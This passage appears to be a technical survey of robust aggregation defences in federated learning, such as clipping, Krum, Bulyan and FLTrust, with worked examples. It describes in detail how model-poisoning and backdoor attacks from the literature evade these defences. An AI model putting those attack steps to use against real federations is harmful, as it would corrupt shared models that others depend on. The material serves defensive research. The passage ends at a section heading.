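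As long as honest clients are in the majority, the median lies between the shortest and longest honest norms, which is enough for the filter to work. Xu and colleagues justify the median with a slightly stronger claim, that it always lies among the honest clients' norms. This is not always true, because two attackers who send updates of length 0.95 to the example cohort would supply the median. If most clients in a cohort are malicious, the attackers can set the limit themselves.

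When data differ across clients, any limit loses more of what honest clients contribute. In the example, the honest client with rare data sent (0.1, 1.2), which has a norm of 1.20 and passes a filter set at twice the median. Suppose instead that this client sends (0.5, 3), because its data differ more or because it trained for more steps. With the five other honest clients and no attackers, its update raises the second coordinate of the plain average to 0.58. Clipping at the median reduces that to 0.25, and filtering at twice the median reduces it to 0.10 because the filter discards the client's update entirely. Clipping therefore suits a federation that wants to learn from unusual clients, though it also keeps a shortened version of every attack.

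### Adaptive robust clipping

Allouah and colleagues propose a limit that depends on the number of attackers the server expects. Adaptive robust clipping (ARC) works as follows for n updates, of which at most f are malicious:

1. Sort the updates by norm, longest first.
2. Calculate k = 2 × (f/n) × (n − f), rounded down.
3. Take the norm of update number k + 1 as the limit, and clip the k longer ones to it.
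4. Pass the results to a robust averaging rule.

With seven updates and f = 2, k is 2 and the limit is the third-largest norm. In the crude attack this is 1.10, so the server shortens both malicious updates and no honest ones. When fewer than half the clients are malicious, the formula gives k ≥ f. At least one of the k + 1 longest updates is then honest, so the limit cannot exceed the longest honest norm. The final average is therefore no longer than the longest honest update, whatever the attackers send. Ordinary robust averaging rules do not have this property. They keep their own guarantee when ARC is applied first, although the constant in that guarantee can be up to three times worse.

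Allouah and colleagues tested ARC against five attacks, two of which adjusted their strength at every step to do the most damage, and reported the worst result of the five. On MNIST with 10 honest clients, one attacker and strongly uneven data, two standard robust rules reached less than 65 per cent accuracy without clipping and just under 98 per cent with ARC. When each honest client held a single digit, accuracy was about 15 per cent without clipping and above 85 per cent with ARC. Clipping made little difference when the data were only moderately uneven and there were few attackers.

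The CIFAR-10 runs had 17 clients, one of them malicious. In the table, a smaller α means more uneven data. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

| Averaging rule | α = 0.2, no clipping | α = 0.2, ARC | α = 0.075, no clipping | α = 0.075, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
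| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 59.9% |
| Plain average, no attacker | 76.5% | | 70% | |

These accuracies are the best each run reached at any point in training, so a server's model may be less accurate if it stops at a different point. The federations were also small, and every client took part in every round.

With ARC, the server chooses f instead of M. f is easier to reason about, but it can still be set too low. If the server in the crude attack expects one malicious client and there are two, k is 1, the limit is 10, and clipping changes nothing. If cohorts are drawn at random, f has to be high enough for those that happen to contain more malicious clients than average. ARC's benefit also depends on a sensible starting model. When Allouah and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by five, accuracy fell to about 10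 per cent with or without ARC, but training without attackers did similarly badly from the same weights.

### Backdoors under a norm limit

Scaling up a backdoor makes the update longer, so limiting update length should be a good defence. Early results differed on how well this works. Bagdasaryan and colleagues combined clipping with random noise, as in differentially private training. The backdoor still worked when attackers made up 5 per cent of a round's 1,000 participants. Limits low enough and noise strong enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

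Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, were more optimistic. They used about 100 images of handwritten digits from each of 3,383 people and drew 30 clients per round. The attacker tried to make the model read 7s written by selected people, 30 of them in most tests, as 1s. It knew the limit M, so it trained a backdoored model whose distance from the current one was at most M/30, then multiplied the change by 30. This made its update just short enough not to be clipped. Sun and colleagues point out that, against such an attacker, filtering and clipping at the same limit are equivalent.

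With one attacker in every round, a norm limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90 per cent of honest updates had norms below 2, so this limit rarely changed them. A limit of 5 was not enough on its own, but adding a little Gaussian noise to every coordinate weakened the backdoor further with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The attack was also weaker when fewer than 1 per cent of clients were malicious.

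The difference between a limit that worked and one that did not was therefore small, and Sun and colleagues give no method for choosing one that works. They also warn that a stronger attack may be possible within the limit, particularly if the attacker can plan over several rounds. The set-up also helped the defence, because honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s, so their training partly repaired the damage.

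*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reproduced the result and found that it does not carry over well to text. On the digits, a limit of 5 with added noise cut the backdoor's success rate from about 88 to 16 per cent. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60 to 70 per cent of the time with a limit of 10. On a set of tweets, a limit of 15 left the success rate at 43 per cent, or about 35 per cent with added noise.

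*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) responds directly to Sun and colleagues with backdoors that target edge cases, inputs so rare that honest clients almost never have them. One backdoor labels photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and another marks positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Honest training has little chance to correct such errors. To stay within the limit, the attacker repeatedly pulls its model back to within a distance M of the current global model as it trains. In a stronger version, it also scales up the result as far as the limit allows.

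In tests with one attack every ten rounds, carefully tuned versions of both attacks got past all five defences, including norm clipping, clipping with noise, and Multi-Krum. A cruder attacker, who only added mislabelled edge cases to its training data and did not limit the norm of its update, also got past clipping. Wang and colleagues suggest that the clipped updates still carried part of the backdoor, which accumulated over many rounds. Lowering the share of malicious clients to as little as 0.5 per cent slowed the attack, but it still succeeded if training ran long enough.

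The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The attack weakened steadily as Wang and colleagues gave honest clients more of the edge cases with correct labels, though it was still fairly strong when those clients held half of them. A norm limit is more effective against a backdoor on common inputs, because honest clients keep correcting it, than against one on inputs that only the attacker has. In Wang and colleagues' tests, stronger noise suppressed the backdoor but also reduced accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes, which are rare inputs, more than on ordinary images.

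They also give a theoretical reason why a backdoor may need only a small change to the model's weights. Suppose that changing a model's inputs by at most ε can make it give the attacker's labels on n examples. Then, under a technical condition on one layer of the network, a change of at most ε√n/ρ to that layer's weights builds in the backdoor permanently without affecting the other training examples. Here ρ measures how distinct the layer's responses to the different examples are. Neural networks are sensitive to small input changes, so the required weight change can be small too, and an attacker can spread it over enough rounds to keep each update within the limit.

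### Small pushes and centred clipping

The same accumulation helps untargeted attacks. With a clipping limit of 3 and a cohort of 30, one attacker can move the model by at most 0.1 in a round, but by up to 10 over 100 rounds if it always pushes in the same direction. Honest updates vary randomly between rounds, so a push smaller than this variation is nearly impossible to detect in any single round.

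*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that for any rule that cannot link a client's updates across rounds, there is a simple training problem on which an error of order δσ²/μ remains, however long training lasts. δ is the share of clients that are malicious, σ² the variance of the honest gradients, and μ the curvature of the loss. The result applies to clipping at the cohort's median, as well as to the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

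Their remedy has two parts. The first, centred clipping, measures length from a reference point v instead of from zero. By default v is the aggregate of the previous round, and the new aggregate is

v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

where the xᵢ are the n updates and τ is the limit. Setting v to zero gives ordinary norm clipping. If the previous aggregate in the example was (1, 0.1) and τ is 0.5, all five honest updates lie within the limit. Each crude malicious update is 11 away from v and shrinks to a pull of 0.5, and the result is (0.83, 0.10), much closer to the honest average than the (0.38, 0.07) from clipping at the median. The limit can be tighter because it only has to cover differences between honest updates and v, and these are smaller than the updates themselves when consecutive rounds resemble each other.

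The hidden attack still passes, since (0.85, 0) is only 0.18 from v. Remembering the last aggregate is not enough to escape the theorem, because the server still treats the updates of each round as anonymous. The second part of the remedy is therefore momentum on the client's side. Each client sends a running average m of its gradients g,

m ← (1 − β) × g + β × m

instead of the latest gradient alone. With β = 0.9 the average covers roughly the last ten gradients, and the random variation among honest clients largely cancels. A malicious push that always points the same way does not cancel, so it stands out more.

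The proof for centred clipping assumes that honest clients draw on identically distributed data and that the malicious share, δ, is at most 10 per cent. It bounds the expected squared error by 4,000 × δ × ρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates. The result shows how the error scales, but at δ = 0.1 the bound is 400 times ρ², which is too large to be a useful figure for a real system.

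The experiments are more encouraging. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, usually five of them malicious, under four attacks. Without momentum, every robust rule, including centred clipping, lost considerable accuracy to an attack that keeps malicious updates within the normal variation among honest ones. With momentum, centred clipping was nearly as accurate as training without attackers and was the best rule in almost every test. Its accuracy was stable for τ between 0.1 and 1,000. At the upper end the rule probably clips almost nothing, so this stability may be due as much to the attacks being mild as to the rule working well across values of τ.

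Momentum is less suited to random selection, because a phone that takes part once in a thousand rounds has no recent gradients to average. Karimireddy and colleagues also require the set of malicious clients to stay the same throughout, and recommend registering participants so that attackers cannot return under new identities.

### Cohorts made up wholly of attackers

Robust averaging rules give no protection against the malicious majorities that small random cohorts occasionally produce. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, clip in a way that bounds the damage even if every client in the cohort is malicious. Their method keeps a running estimate g of the gradient and corrects it a little each round:

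1. The server moves the model from x to x′ = x − γg, where γ is the learning rate.
2. It tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability p.
3. On tails, it draws a small cohort. Each client calculates how much its gradient changed between x and x′, using a small batch of its data.
4. The server clips every reported change to length λ = α × ‖x′ − x‖, combines the clipped changes with a robust averaging rule, and adds the result to g.
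5. On heads, it draws a larger cohort and asks for full gradients at x′, without clipping. Their robust average replaces g.

The limit in step 4 works because the gradient of a smooth loss cannot change much over a short step. If 𝓛 is the smoothness constant, an honest client's gradient changes by at most 𝓛 × ‖x′ − x‖. Setting α to 2𝓛 therefore avoids clipping honest changes, unless the clients compress their messages. With 𝓛 = 10 and a step of length 0.01, the limit is 0.2. A wholly malicious cohort can then shift g by at most about 0.2, as long as the averaging rule never returns a vector longer than its longest input. The steps become shorter as training converges, so the possible damage also shrinks.

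The large cohorts in step 5 have no such protection, so the share of attackers in them must never exceed what the averaging rule tolerates. If 20 of 100 clients are attackers and the rule tolerates 40 per cent, the large cohort needs at least 50 clients. The proof also assumes that the server knows an upper bound below one half on the share of malicious clients, that the differences between honest clients' gradients are bounded, and that the loss is smooth with a known constant. This constant is unknown for a neural network, so α becomes another setting to tune.

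Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method on a simple classification task with 15 honest and five malicious clients, drawing four clients per round. In their shift-back attack, malicious clients behave honestly until they make up a majority of the clients drawn in a round, and then push the model back towards its starting point. They have a majority in only about 3 per cent of rounds, but without clipping the model never moved away from its starting point. With clipping, it converged to the exact solution for every value of the multiplier α they tried, though more slowly for poorly chosen values.

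They also suggest a version for other robust methods that clips each update's difference from the previous aggregate, again with a limit proportional to the last model step. This version, which has no proof yet, is close to centred clipping, but it uses a robust rule in place of the average and a limit that shrinks during training. On unevenly divided MNIST data with 20 clients, adding this clipping did no harm under three standard attacks, and no method withstood the shift-back attack without it.

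Allouah and colleagues, in their paper on cohort sizes, object to the error that remains after convergence in Malinovsky and colleagues' bound. This error grows in proportion to ζ²/p, where ζ² measures how much honest clients' gradients differ. Allouah and colleagues' own bound has no factor 1/p. To keep computation comparable with ordinary training, p must be at most about the batch size divided by the number of examples per client. With batches of 32, 1/p is about 19 for a client with 600 examples and almost 1,900 for a hospital with 60,000 records. A larger p reduces the error but requires full gradients from a large cohort more often.

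The objection also includes the claim that the method needs all clients in the heads rounds, but the later version of the paper allows a large cohort instead. The factor 1/p remains in both versions. The experiment with exact convergence doesn't show how much this factor matters, because every client had the entire dataset, so ζ was zero and the disputed term vanished. Allouah and colleagues avoid the factor only by drawing cohorts large enough that malicious clients almost never form a majority. Clipping gradient differences is therefore most attractive when the server cannot draw that many clients and the clients' data are fairly similar.

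## Distance-based selection: keeping the updates closest to the others

Limiting the length of an update leaves the attacker free to choose its direction. A rule that compares whole vectors can catch a backward update of ordinary length, such as (-1, 0), because that update is about two units from every honest update in the example. The standard rule of this kind is Krum, by Blanchard and colleagues. According to *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025), it still appears most often in this literature.

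### Krum step by step

The server has n updates and assumes that at most f are malicious.

1. It calculates the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it finds the n − f − 2 nearest other updates.
3. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours. The sum is the update's score.
4. It uses the update with the lowest score as the result of the round and ignores the rest. In a tie, the client with the smallest identifier wins.

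Two attackers can defeat the simpler rule of summing each update's squared distances to all the others. In the example cohort, one could send (-60, 0) and the other (-9.2, 0.08), which is the mean of all seven updates. The mean of a set of vectors has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the rule selects the second attacker's update. Krum ignores the updates farthest from the one it is scoring, so sending (-60, 0) no longer helps.

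The rule needs n to be at least 2f + 3. A malicious update can have f − 1 identical copies from fellow attackers, which add nothing to its score. The other n − 2f − 1 neighbours counted in the score must be honest, and the condition ensures that there are at least two of them. With seven updates, the rule allows for two attackers. Small random cohorts can easily fail to meet the condition.

Computing time grows as n² × (d + log n), where n is the number of updates and d is the number of weights in the model. Each pair of updates needs a distance, and each distance involves every weight. Seven updates form 21 pairs, 100 form 4,950 and 1,000 form 499,500.

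With n = 7 and f = 2, each score covers three neighbours. Under the crude attack, the neighbours of (0.9, 0.2) are (0.8, 0.1) and (1, 0.3), each at a squared distance of 0.02, and (1, 0), at 0.05.

| Update | Score, crude attack | Score, hidden attack |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.12 | 0.065 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| (1.1, -0.1) | 0.28 | 0.165 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| (1, 0.3) | 0.19 | 0.19 |
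| Each malicious update | 235.5 | 0.035 |

Krum picks the honest update (0.9, 0.2) under the crude attack and the malicious update (0.85, 0) under the hidden attack. The two hidden updates are identical, so each has a neighbour at distance zero, and both are close to (0.8, 0.1) and (1, 0).

### Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Krum keeps a single update, so its result carries all of that client's noise. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 5, its result under the crude attack is exactly the honest average, (0.96, 0.10). Under the hidden attack, it keeps both malicious updates and drops the honest updates (1.1, -0.1) and (1, 0.3), which gives an average of (0.88, 0.06).

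This version scores the updates once. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (2026) defines Multi-Krum the same way and criticises it for judging updates individually rather than as a set, so that a malicious update close to its neighbours is accepted. Blanchard and colleagues' own version selects one update, removes it and rescores the rest, repeating until it has m updates, which multiplies the computation by m. Their proof covers only this version and requires n − m > 2f + 2, so keeping five updates with two attackers present would require a cohort of at least 12.

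In large models, both rules can also miss an update that changes a single weight drastically. Suppose a model has a million weights, and honest updates vary in each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 200. If an attacker sends the honest average with one weight shifted by 9, which is 900 standard deviations, the squared distance from that update to each honest one is only about 181, so it looks more central than an honest update.

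*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) drew attention to this problem and proposed Bulyan, which adds a check on each weight:

1. The server runs Krum repeatedly, moving each winner into a set, until the set holds n − 2f updates.
2. For each weight separately, it averages the n − 4f values in the set that lie closest to their median.

The value shifted by 9 is far from the median, so step 2 drops it. But Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so tolerating two attackers requires 11 updates. The server selects seven of these and averages three values for each weight. Bulyan also runs Krum many times per round. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) proves that a later version, multi-Bulyan, learns at (n − f)/n of the speed of plain averaging, or 90 per cent with 10 attackers among 100 clients.

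Checking each weight separately also matters when corruption affects different weights in different updates, for instance through faulty transmission. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no rule that returns one of the received updates unchanged, as Krum does, can withstand this kind of corruption.

### What the guarantee covers

Blanchard and colleagues call a rule F resilient if its expected result still points broadly along the true gradient g:

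⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) × ‖g‖² > 0

for some angle α below 90 degrees. A technical condition also limits how widely the result can vary. They prove that Krum meets this definition if honest updates are independent draws from one distribution and

η × S < ‖g‖, where η² = 2 × ( n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2) )

S is the typical distance between an honest update and g (the root mean square).

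For n = 7 and f = 2, η is √54, or about 7.3, so S must be below 14 per cent of the gradient's length. Estimated from the five honest updates in the example, S is about 0.195, or 20 per cent, so the guarantee does not cover even these closely grouped updates. Training batches about 2.2 times as large would bring S below the limit, because S falls with the square root of the batch size. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, η is 36 and S must be below 3 per cent. Any noise that clients add for privacy also raises S; *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses the same condition for Krum in that setting.

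The condition also fails late in successful training, because the gradient shrinks and the noise does not. Blanchard and colleagues' convergence theorem therefore guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most η × S.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a bound that does not need identically distributed data. It covers a slight variant of Krum that discards f updates per score instead of f + 1. The squared error, measured from the honest average, is at most

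6 × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

times the mean squared distance of honest updates from that average. In the example the factor is 10, which allows an error of 0.55. The hidden attack causes an error of only 0.15, so it succeeds without breaking the guarantee. With uneven data the bound still holds, but the spread it multiplies may be so large that it excludes very little.

The server must also guess f, the number of malicious clients. Guessing too high is safer than guessing too low, but it weakens the protection. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that when the guess f′ is at least f, the chosen update's summed squared distance to its n − f′ nearest neighbours is at most twice the summed squared spread of the honest updates. Only n − f′ − f of these neighbours are guaranteed to be honest. With 20 clients and four attackers, a correct guess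 of four guarantees 12 honest neighbours, while a guess of eight guarantees only eight.

*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) proves that Krum and Multi-Krum can be unboundedly worse than the best achievable approximation to the geometric median. The proof uses a case where no client sends a malicious vector, so the best achievable error is zero. Krum still has some error because it must return one of the updates it received, and the ratio of its error to the best achievable error is infinite even if Krum's error is tiny.

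### When small errors add up

The hidden attack does little damage in a single step. Krum's result is 0.15 from the honest average, compared with 0.12 when it picks the honest update (0.9, 0.2). Multi-Krum's result is 0.09 away. The model still moves in nearly the right direction and almost as far as it should.

As with clipping, a push that always points the same way accumulates. Over 100 rounds, a malicious error of 0.15 per round adds up to 15, while errors of 0.12 per round from picking honest updates typically add up to only about 1.2. But if honest updates kept their present size, the model would have moved 96 units in the right direction, so an error of 15 would slow it without stopping it.

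Late in training, the honest average is smaller. We can represent this by subtracting (0.91, 0.09) from every update, which reduces the honest average to (0.05, 0.01). This leaves all the distances unchanged, so both rules select the same clients as before.

| Result under the hidden attack | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest average, for comparison | (0.96, 0.10) | (0.05, 0.01) |
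| Plain average | (0.93, 0.07) | (0.02, -0.02) |
| Multi-Krum, keeping five | (0.88, 0.06) | (-0.03, -0.03) |
| Krum | (0.85, 0) | (-0.06, -0.09) |

Krum and Multi-Krum now move the model backwards, while plain averaging still makes slight progress. The damage therefore adds up when the attackers keep pushing in the same direction and the differences between honest clients are large compared with what those clients have in common.

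The damage can also accumulate quickly if the rule often selects the attacker's update. In an experiment with 10 clients in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum chose the malicious client's update in 34 of 40 rounds. The attacker wanted a backdoor in a model that otherwise worked, but Krum selected too few honest updates to keep the model accurate, and it became useless.

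### Attacks that stay close

**A Little Is Enough** hides in the noise. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, have every attacker send

μⱼ + z × σⱼ

for each weight j, where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values. The attackers don't need to see other clients' updates, because they can estimate both quantities from honest training on their own clients.

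The attack works on Krum because, in a large model, a malicious update can be closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. If all d weights vary independently with standard deviation σ, two honest updates are at a squared distance of about 2dσ², while a malicious update is at about (1 + z²)dσ² from each honest one. The second distance is smaller when z is below 1, and identical copies of the malicious update lower its score further.

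Baruch and colleagues derived their range for z from the trimmed mean instead. They asked how far a malicious value can be from the average while enough honest values still lie beyond it to make it the median. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, two honest values are enough, and z can be 1.75. For the 12 attackers among 51 clients in their MNIST test, the same calculation gives only about 0.6. They used 1.5, and Krum still selected the malicious updates.

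On CIFAR-10, with 20 per cent of 51 clients malicious and z = 1, accuracy fell by 66 per cent under Krum, 52 under Bulyan, 45 under a trimmed mean and 28 under plain averaging. These must be relative losses, because the model reached only 59.6 per cent without an attack. Plain averaging did best because it diluted the malicious updates with the honest ones. It still has no defence against a scaled update, and an attacker who is unsure which rule is in use can assign one client to each attack.

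The same approach can plant a backdoor. With z = 0.2 and a bright square in the corner of the image as the trigger, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 95 per cent under Krum and 7 per cent under plain averaging. On MNIST, a stronger setting raised the rate under plain averaging to 100 per cent as well. Baruch and colleagues assume evenly distributed data throughout, so differences between clients cannot explain their results.

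In **inner product manipulation**, all attackers send −ε times the average of the honest updates, with a small ε, so that the inner product of the server's result and the true gradient becomes negative. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives an example in which each update is a single number. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.217, and three attackers send -0.1. Each malicious update scores 0.0244, and the lowest honest score is 0.0304. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so it returns -0.1 and the model moves in the wrong direction.

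In the two-weight example, the attack fails early in training. With ε = 0.1, both attackers send about (-0.10, -0.01), which scores 1.85, compared with 0.09 for the best honest update. In the late cohort, the attack works even with ε = 1. The attackers send (-0.05, -0.01), which scores 0.020, compared with 0.028 for the best honest update.

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 11 attackers among 25 clients, the most that Krum's condition allows. Krum failed when ε was small and also at 1, but resisted the attack at 10. This explains why Krum did well in Blanchard and colleagues' own experiments, where the attackers sent the opposite vector at a large scale. Xie and colleagues argue that the original theorem's noise condition eventually fails as the gradient approaches zero, which is the situation their attack uses, but they do not claim that the theorem is wrong.

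**The attack on Krum** in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) searches for the largest change to the model that Krum will accept. The attacker first records whether each weight would rise or fall without an attack, as a vector s of plus and minus ones. One malicious client then sends the current model minus λs, and the others send near-copies to support it. The attacker starts λ at an upper bound and halves it until Krum selects the malicious model.

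In the early cohort no λ works, because the honest updates are too close together. In the late cohort s is (1, 1) and any λ just under 0.08 works, so both attackers can send almost (-0.08, -0.08). If the attackers cannot see the honest updates, they estimate s by training honestly on their own clients.

Fang and colleagues ran their main tests with 20 attackers among 100 clients and moderately uneven data. The table gives error rates for a neural network on MNIST.

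| Rule | No attack | Falsified labels | Attackers know only their own clients | Attackers know every client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Falsified labels had little effect on Krum, but it failed under the attack designed for it. Knowing the honest updates made that attack only slightly more effective. Even without an attack, Krum had nearly twice the error of the other rules because it learns from one client per round. On a small breast cancer dataset, however, the attack raised Krum's error only from 3 to 17 per cent, about the same increase as for the other two rules.

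*XFED* (2026) describes **Min-Max** and **Min-Sum** as attacks that make malicious updates indistinguishable from honest ones by distance. Neither targets a particular rule. The attacker starts from the average of the honest updates and moves as far in a harmful direction as a limit allows. In Min-Max, the malicious update can be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to all honest updates can be no larger than the largest such sum for an honest update.

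In the early cohort, moving the malicious updates straight back from the honest average puts them at about (0.73, 0.08) under the Min-Max attack and (0.72, 0.07) under Min-Sum. Both positions are further from the honest average than the hidden attack's. Krum still picks the honest update (0.8, 0.1) against either attack, but Multi-Krum accepts both malicious updates when it keeps five.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) proposes a **mimicry** attack, in which every attacker copies the update of one honest client. If both attackers in the example copy (1, 0), that update has two neighbours at distance zero, so its score falls to 0.02 and Krum selects it. This does no harm when clients hold similar data, and every robust rule in the paper's tests kept its accuracy under those conditions. With uneven data, the model learns too much from one client and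 too little from the rest. The server cannot filter out the copies as abnormal, because they are identical to a genuine update.

### Honest minorities look like attackers

Uneven data also causes damage without attackers. If the client with rare data, which sends (0.1, 1.2), joins the example cohort under the hidden attack, there are eight updates and each score uses four neighbours. The rare client's update scores 6.96, and no other scores above 0.31. Multi-Krum set to keep six updates discards this one and the honest (1, 0.3), and keeps both attackers' updates. The six honest updates average (0.82, 0.28), but the server's result is (0.92, 0.03), which loses almost all of the honest change to the second weight.

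Removing the attackers would not help the rare client, because a server that always drops the two highest-scoring updates would still drop the rare client's update in every round it joins. The model would never learn from that client's data.

No distance measure can always distinguish unusual honest clients from attackers. Suppose 80 clients send similar updates, and another 20 send updates that are just as similar to each other but different from those of the 80. The 20 may be hospitals in a region with an unusual patient population, or they may be one attacker's accounts. If the updates are the same in both cases, a rule that uses only the updates must treat them the same way. An operator who expects some honest clients to differ from the majority must therefore accept some influence from attackers or use information beyond the updates.

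### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Two fixes make the updates more alike before the server applies Krum or another robust rule. Bucketing, proposed in the same paper as mimicry, shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s, and replaces each group with its average. The averages of honest groups differ less than the individual updates, with squared distances typically smaller by a factor of s. Bucketing also averages an unusual client's update with others. If the rare update is paired with (1, 0), their average is (0.55, 0.6), which is about half as far from the majority.

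However, averaging lets one malicious update corrupt the average of its whole group. In the worst case, f attackers corrupt f of the n/s averages, so the malicious share grows by a factor of s. Krum still needs at least 2f + 3 groups. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, it needs 43. Groups of two leave 50, but groups of three leave only 34. With 24 or more attackers, even groups of two are too large. Bucketing is also impossible in the eight-client example, because Krum needs seven groups to tolerate two attackers.

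*Fixing by Mixing* also objects that bucketing's guarantee holds only on average over the random shuffles. An unlucky shuffle can group similar clients together and leave the averages as far apart as before. The paper instead proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which was applied before the trimmed mean in the FEMNIST test with 150 clients. This step uses no randomness and replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. With this step added, the error bound shrinks as the share of malicious clients falls, whereas the factor for Krum alone never falls below 6.

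In the example, mixing under the crude attack replaces each honest update with the average of all five honest updates, and Krum returns that average, (0.96, 0.10). Under the hidden attack, Krum with mixing returns (0.88, 0.06), the same as Multi-Krum keeping five. The error is smaller than the 0.15 for Krum without mixing, but the attackers still supply two of the five updates in the average.

Mixing does not help the rare client. In the cohort of eight, each of the other seven updates has its six closest among those seven, so the rare update never enters their averages. Krum then returns (0.92, 0.03), the same poor result as Multi-Krum. Mixing removes differences among honest clients that largely resemble one another, but it leaves out a small, distinct minority. Bucketing gives that minority its best chance because it combines clients' updates whether or not they are close.

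### Other reference points for distance

Krum compares each update with the rest of the cohort, so attackers can influence the standard by which the server judges them. To prevent this, FLTrust compares each update with a reference update g₀, which the server computes each round by training on its own small, clean dataset. The server weights each client's update u by the cosine of the angle between u and g₀, or by zero if the cosine is negative. It then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes the weighted average.

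If g₀ is (1, 0), the crude attack has a cosine of -1, so it gets no weight. The hidden update gets full weight, but rescaling turns it into (1, 0), so it no longer slows training down. An attacker can't push against g₀ but can still push sideways. The sideways push is strongest at 45 degrees, where the update's weight is 0.71 and the sideways part of its contribution is half the length of g₀. Since no step depends on how many clients agree, the method can work even when most of a cohort is malicious.

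The result then depends on the server's clean dataset. The rare client's update has a cosine of only 0.08, so the server gives it almost no weight unless that dataset includes examples like the client's. Many federations, however, exist because the server has no representative data.

Using clean data does not always stop an attack. Fang and colleagues tried another defense of this kind, in which the server removes the updates that most increase the loss on a validation set and then applies a robust rule. It worked against their attack on the trimmed mean but not against their attack on Krum.

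Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed FoolsGold in 2018. Unlike Krum, it treats close similarity as a sign that one adversary controls several clients. The server adds up each client's past updates, compares these totals by cosine similarity, and reduces the weight of clients whose totals are too alike. It would therefore reduce the weight of two attackers who keep sending (0.85, 0), whereas Krum would favour them because their updates are identical.

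The method has the opposite weakness to Krum's, because it needs honest clients to differ. Baruch and colleagues point out that it relies heavily on uneven data. In the example, the honest updates (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so they look almost as suspicious as the attackers. The method also can't detect a lone attacker by similarity, since no other attacker sends a matching update. Attackers who mimic an honest client could also lower its weight along with their own. FoolsGold makes more sense than Krum for a federation where clients differ strongly, anyone can enrol, and fake accounts are the main worry.

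A client's own past can also serve as a reference. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2020) proves that client-side momentum, which Karimireddy and colleagues combine with centred clipping, lowers the ratio of noise to gradient length at the server. This ratio determines whether Krum's guarantee applies. With β = 0.9 and a gradient that hardly changes between rounds, the noise shrinks to about 23 per cent of its original level. In the early cohort, S falls from 0.195 to about 0.045, and η × S falls from 1.43 to 0.33. The guarantee now covers the cohort because η × S is well below the gradient length of 0.97.

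Late in training it still does not, because the gradient's length is only 0.05. Momentum also does not reduce lasting differences between clients. A client with rare data is just as far from the others after ten rounds of averaging as after one, and so is an attacker who has added the same small offset to its updates from the start.

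## The experiments on contrastive federated learning

Most of the results so far come from image classifiers. In a poster presented at SciDataCon in Brisbane in October 2025, Ginanjar applies all three kinds of rule to contrastive federated learning, a method for organisations that hold different columns of the same table. The abstract mentions measurements of how well each rule works but gives no results. It does not define the rules either, so the clipping-based selection could be norm clipping or norm filtering, and the distance-based selection could be Krum, Multi-Krum or something else.

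Ginanjar does not seem to have published results for the clipping-based and distance-based rules. The event page for Ginanjar's poster has no materials, and the publication list on the University of Queensland's page *Mr Achmad Ginanjar* includes no thesis and no paper on either rule. It includes an April 2026 conference paper by the same four authors, but its title mentions only random selection. The available evidence is therefore the paper on random selection that Ginanjar and colleagues released in May 2025.

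### Learning from different columns

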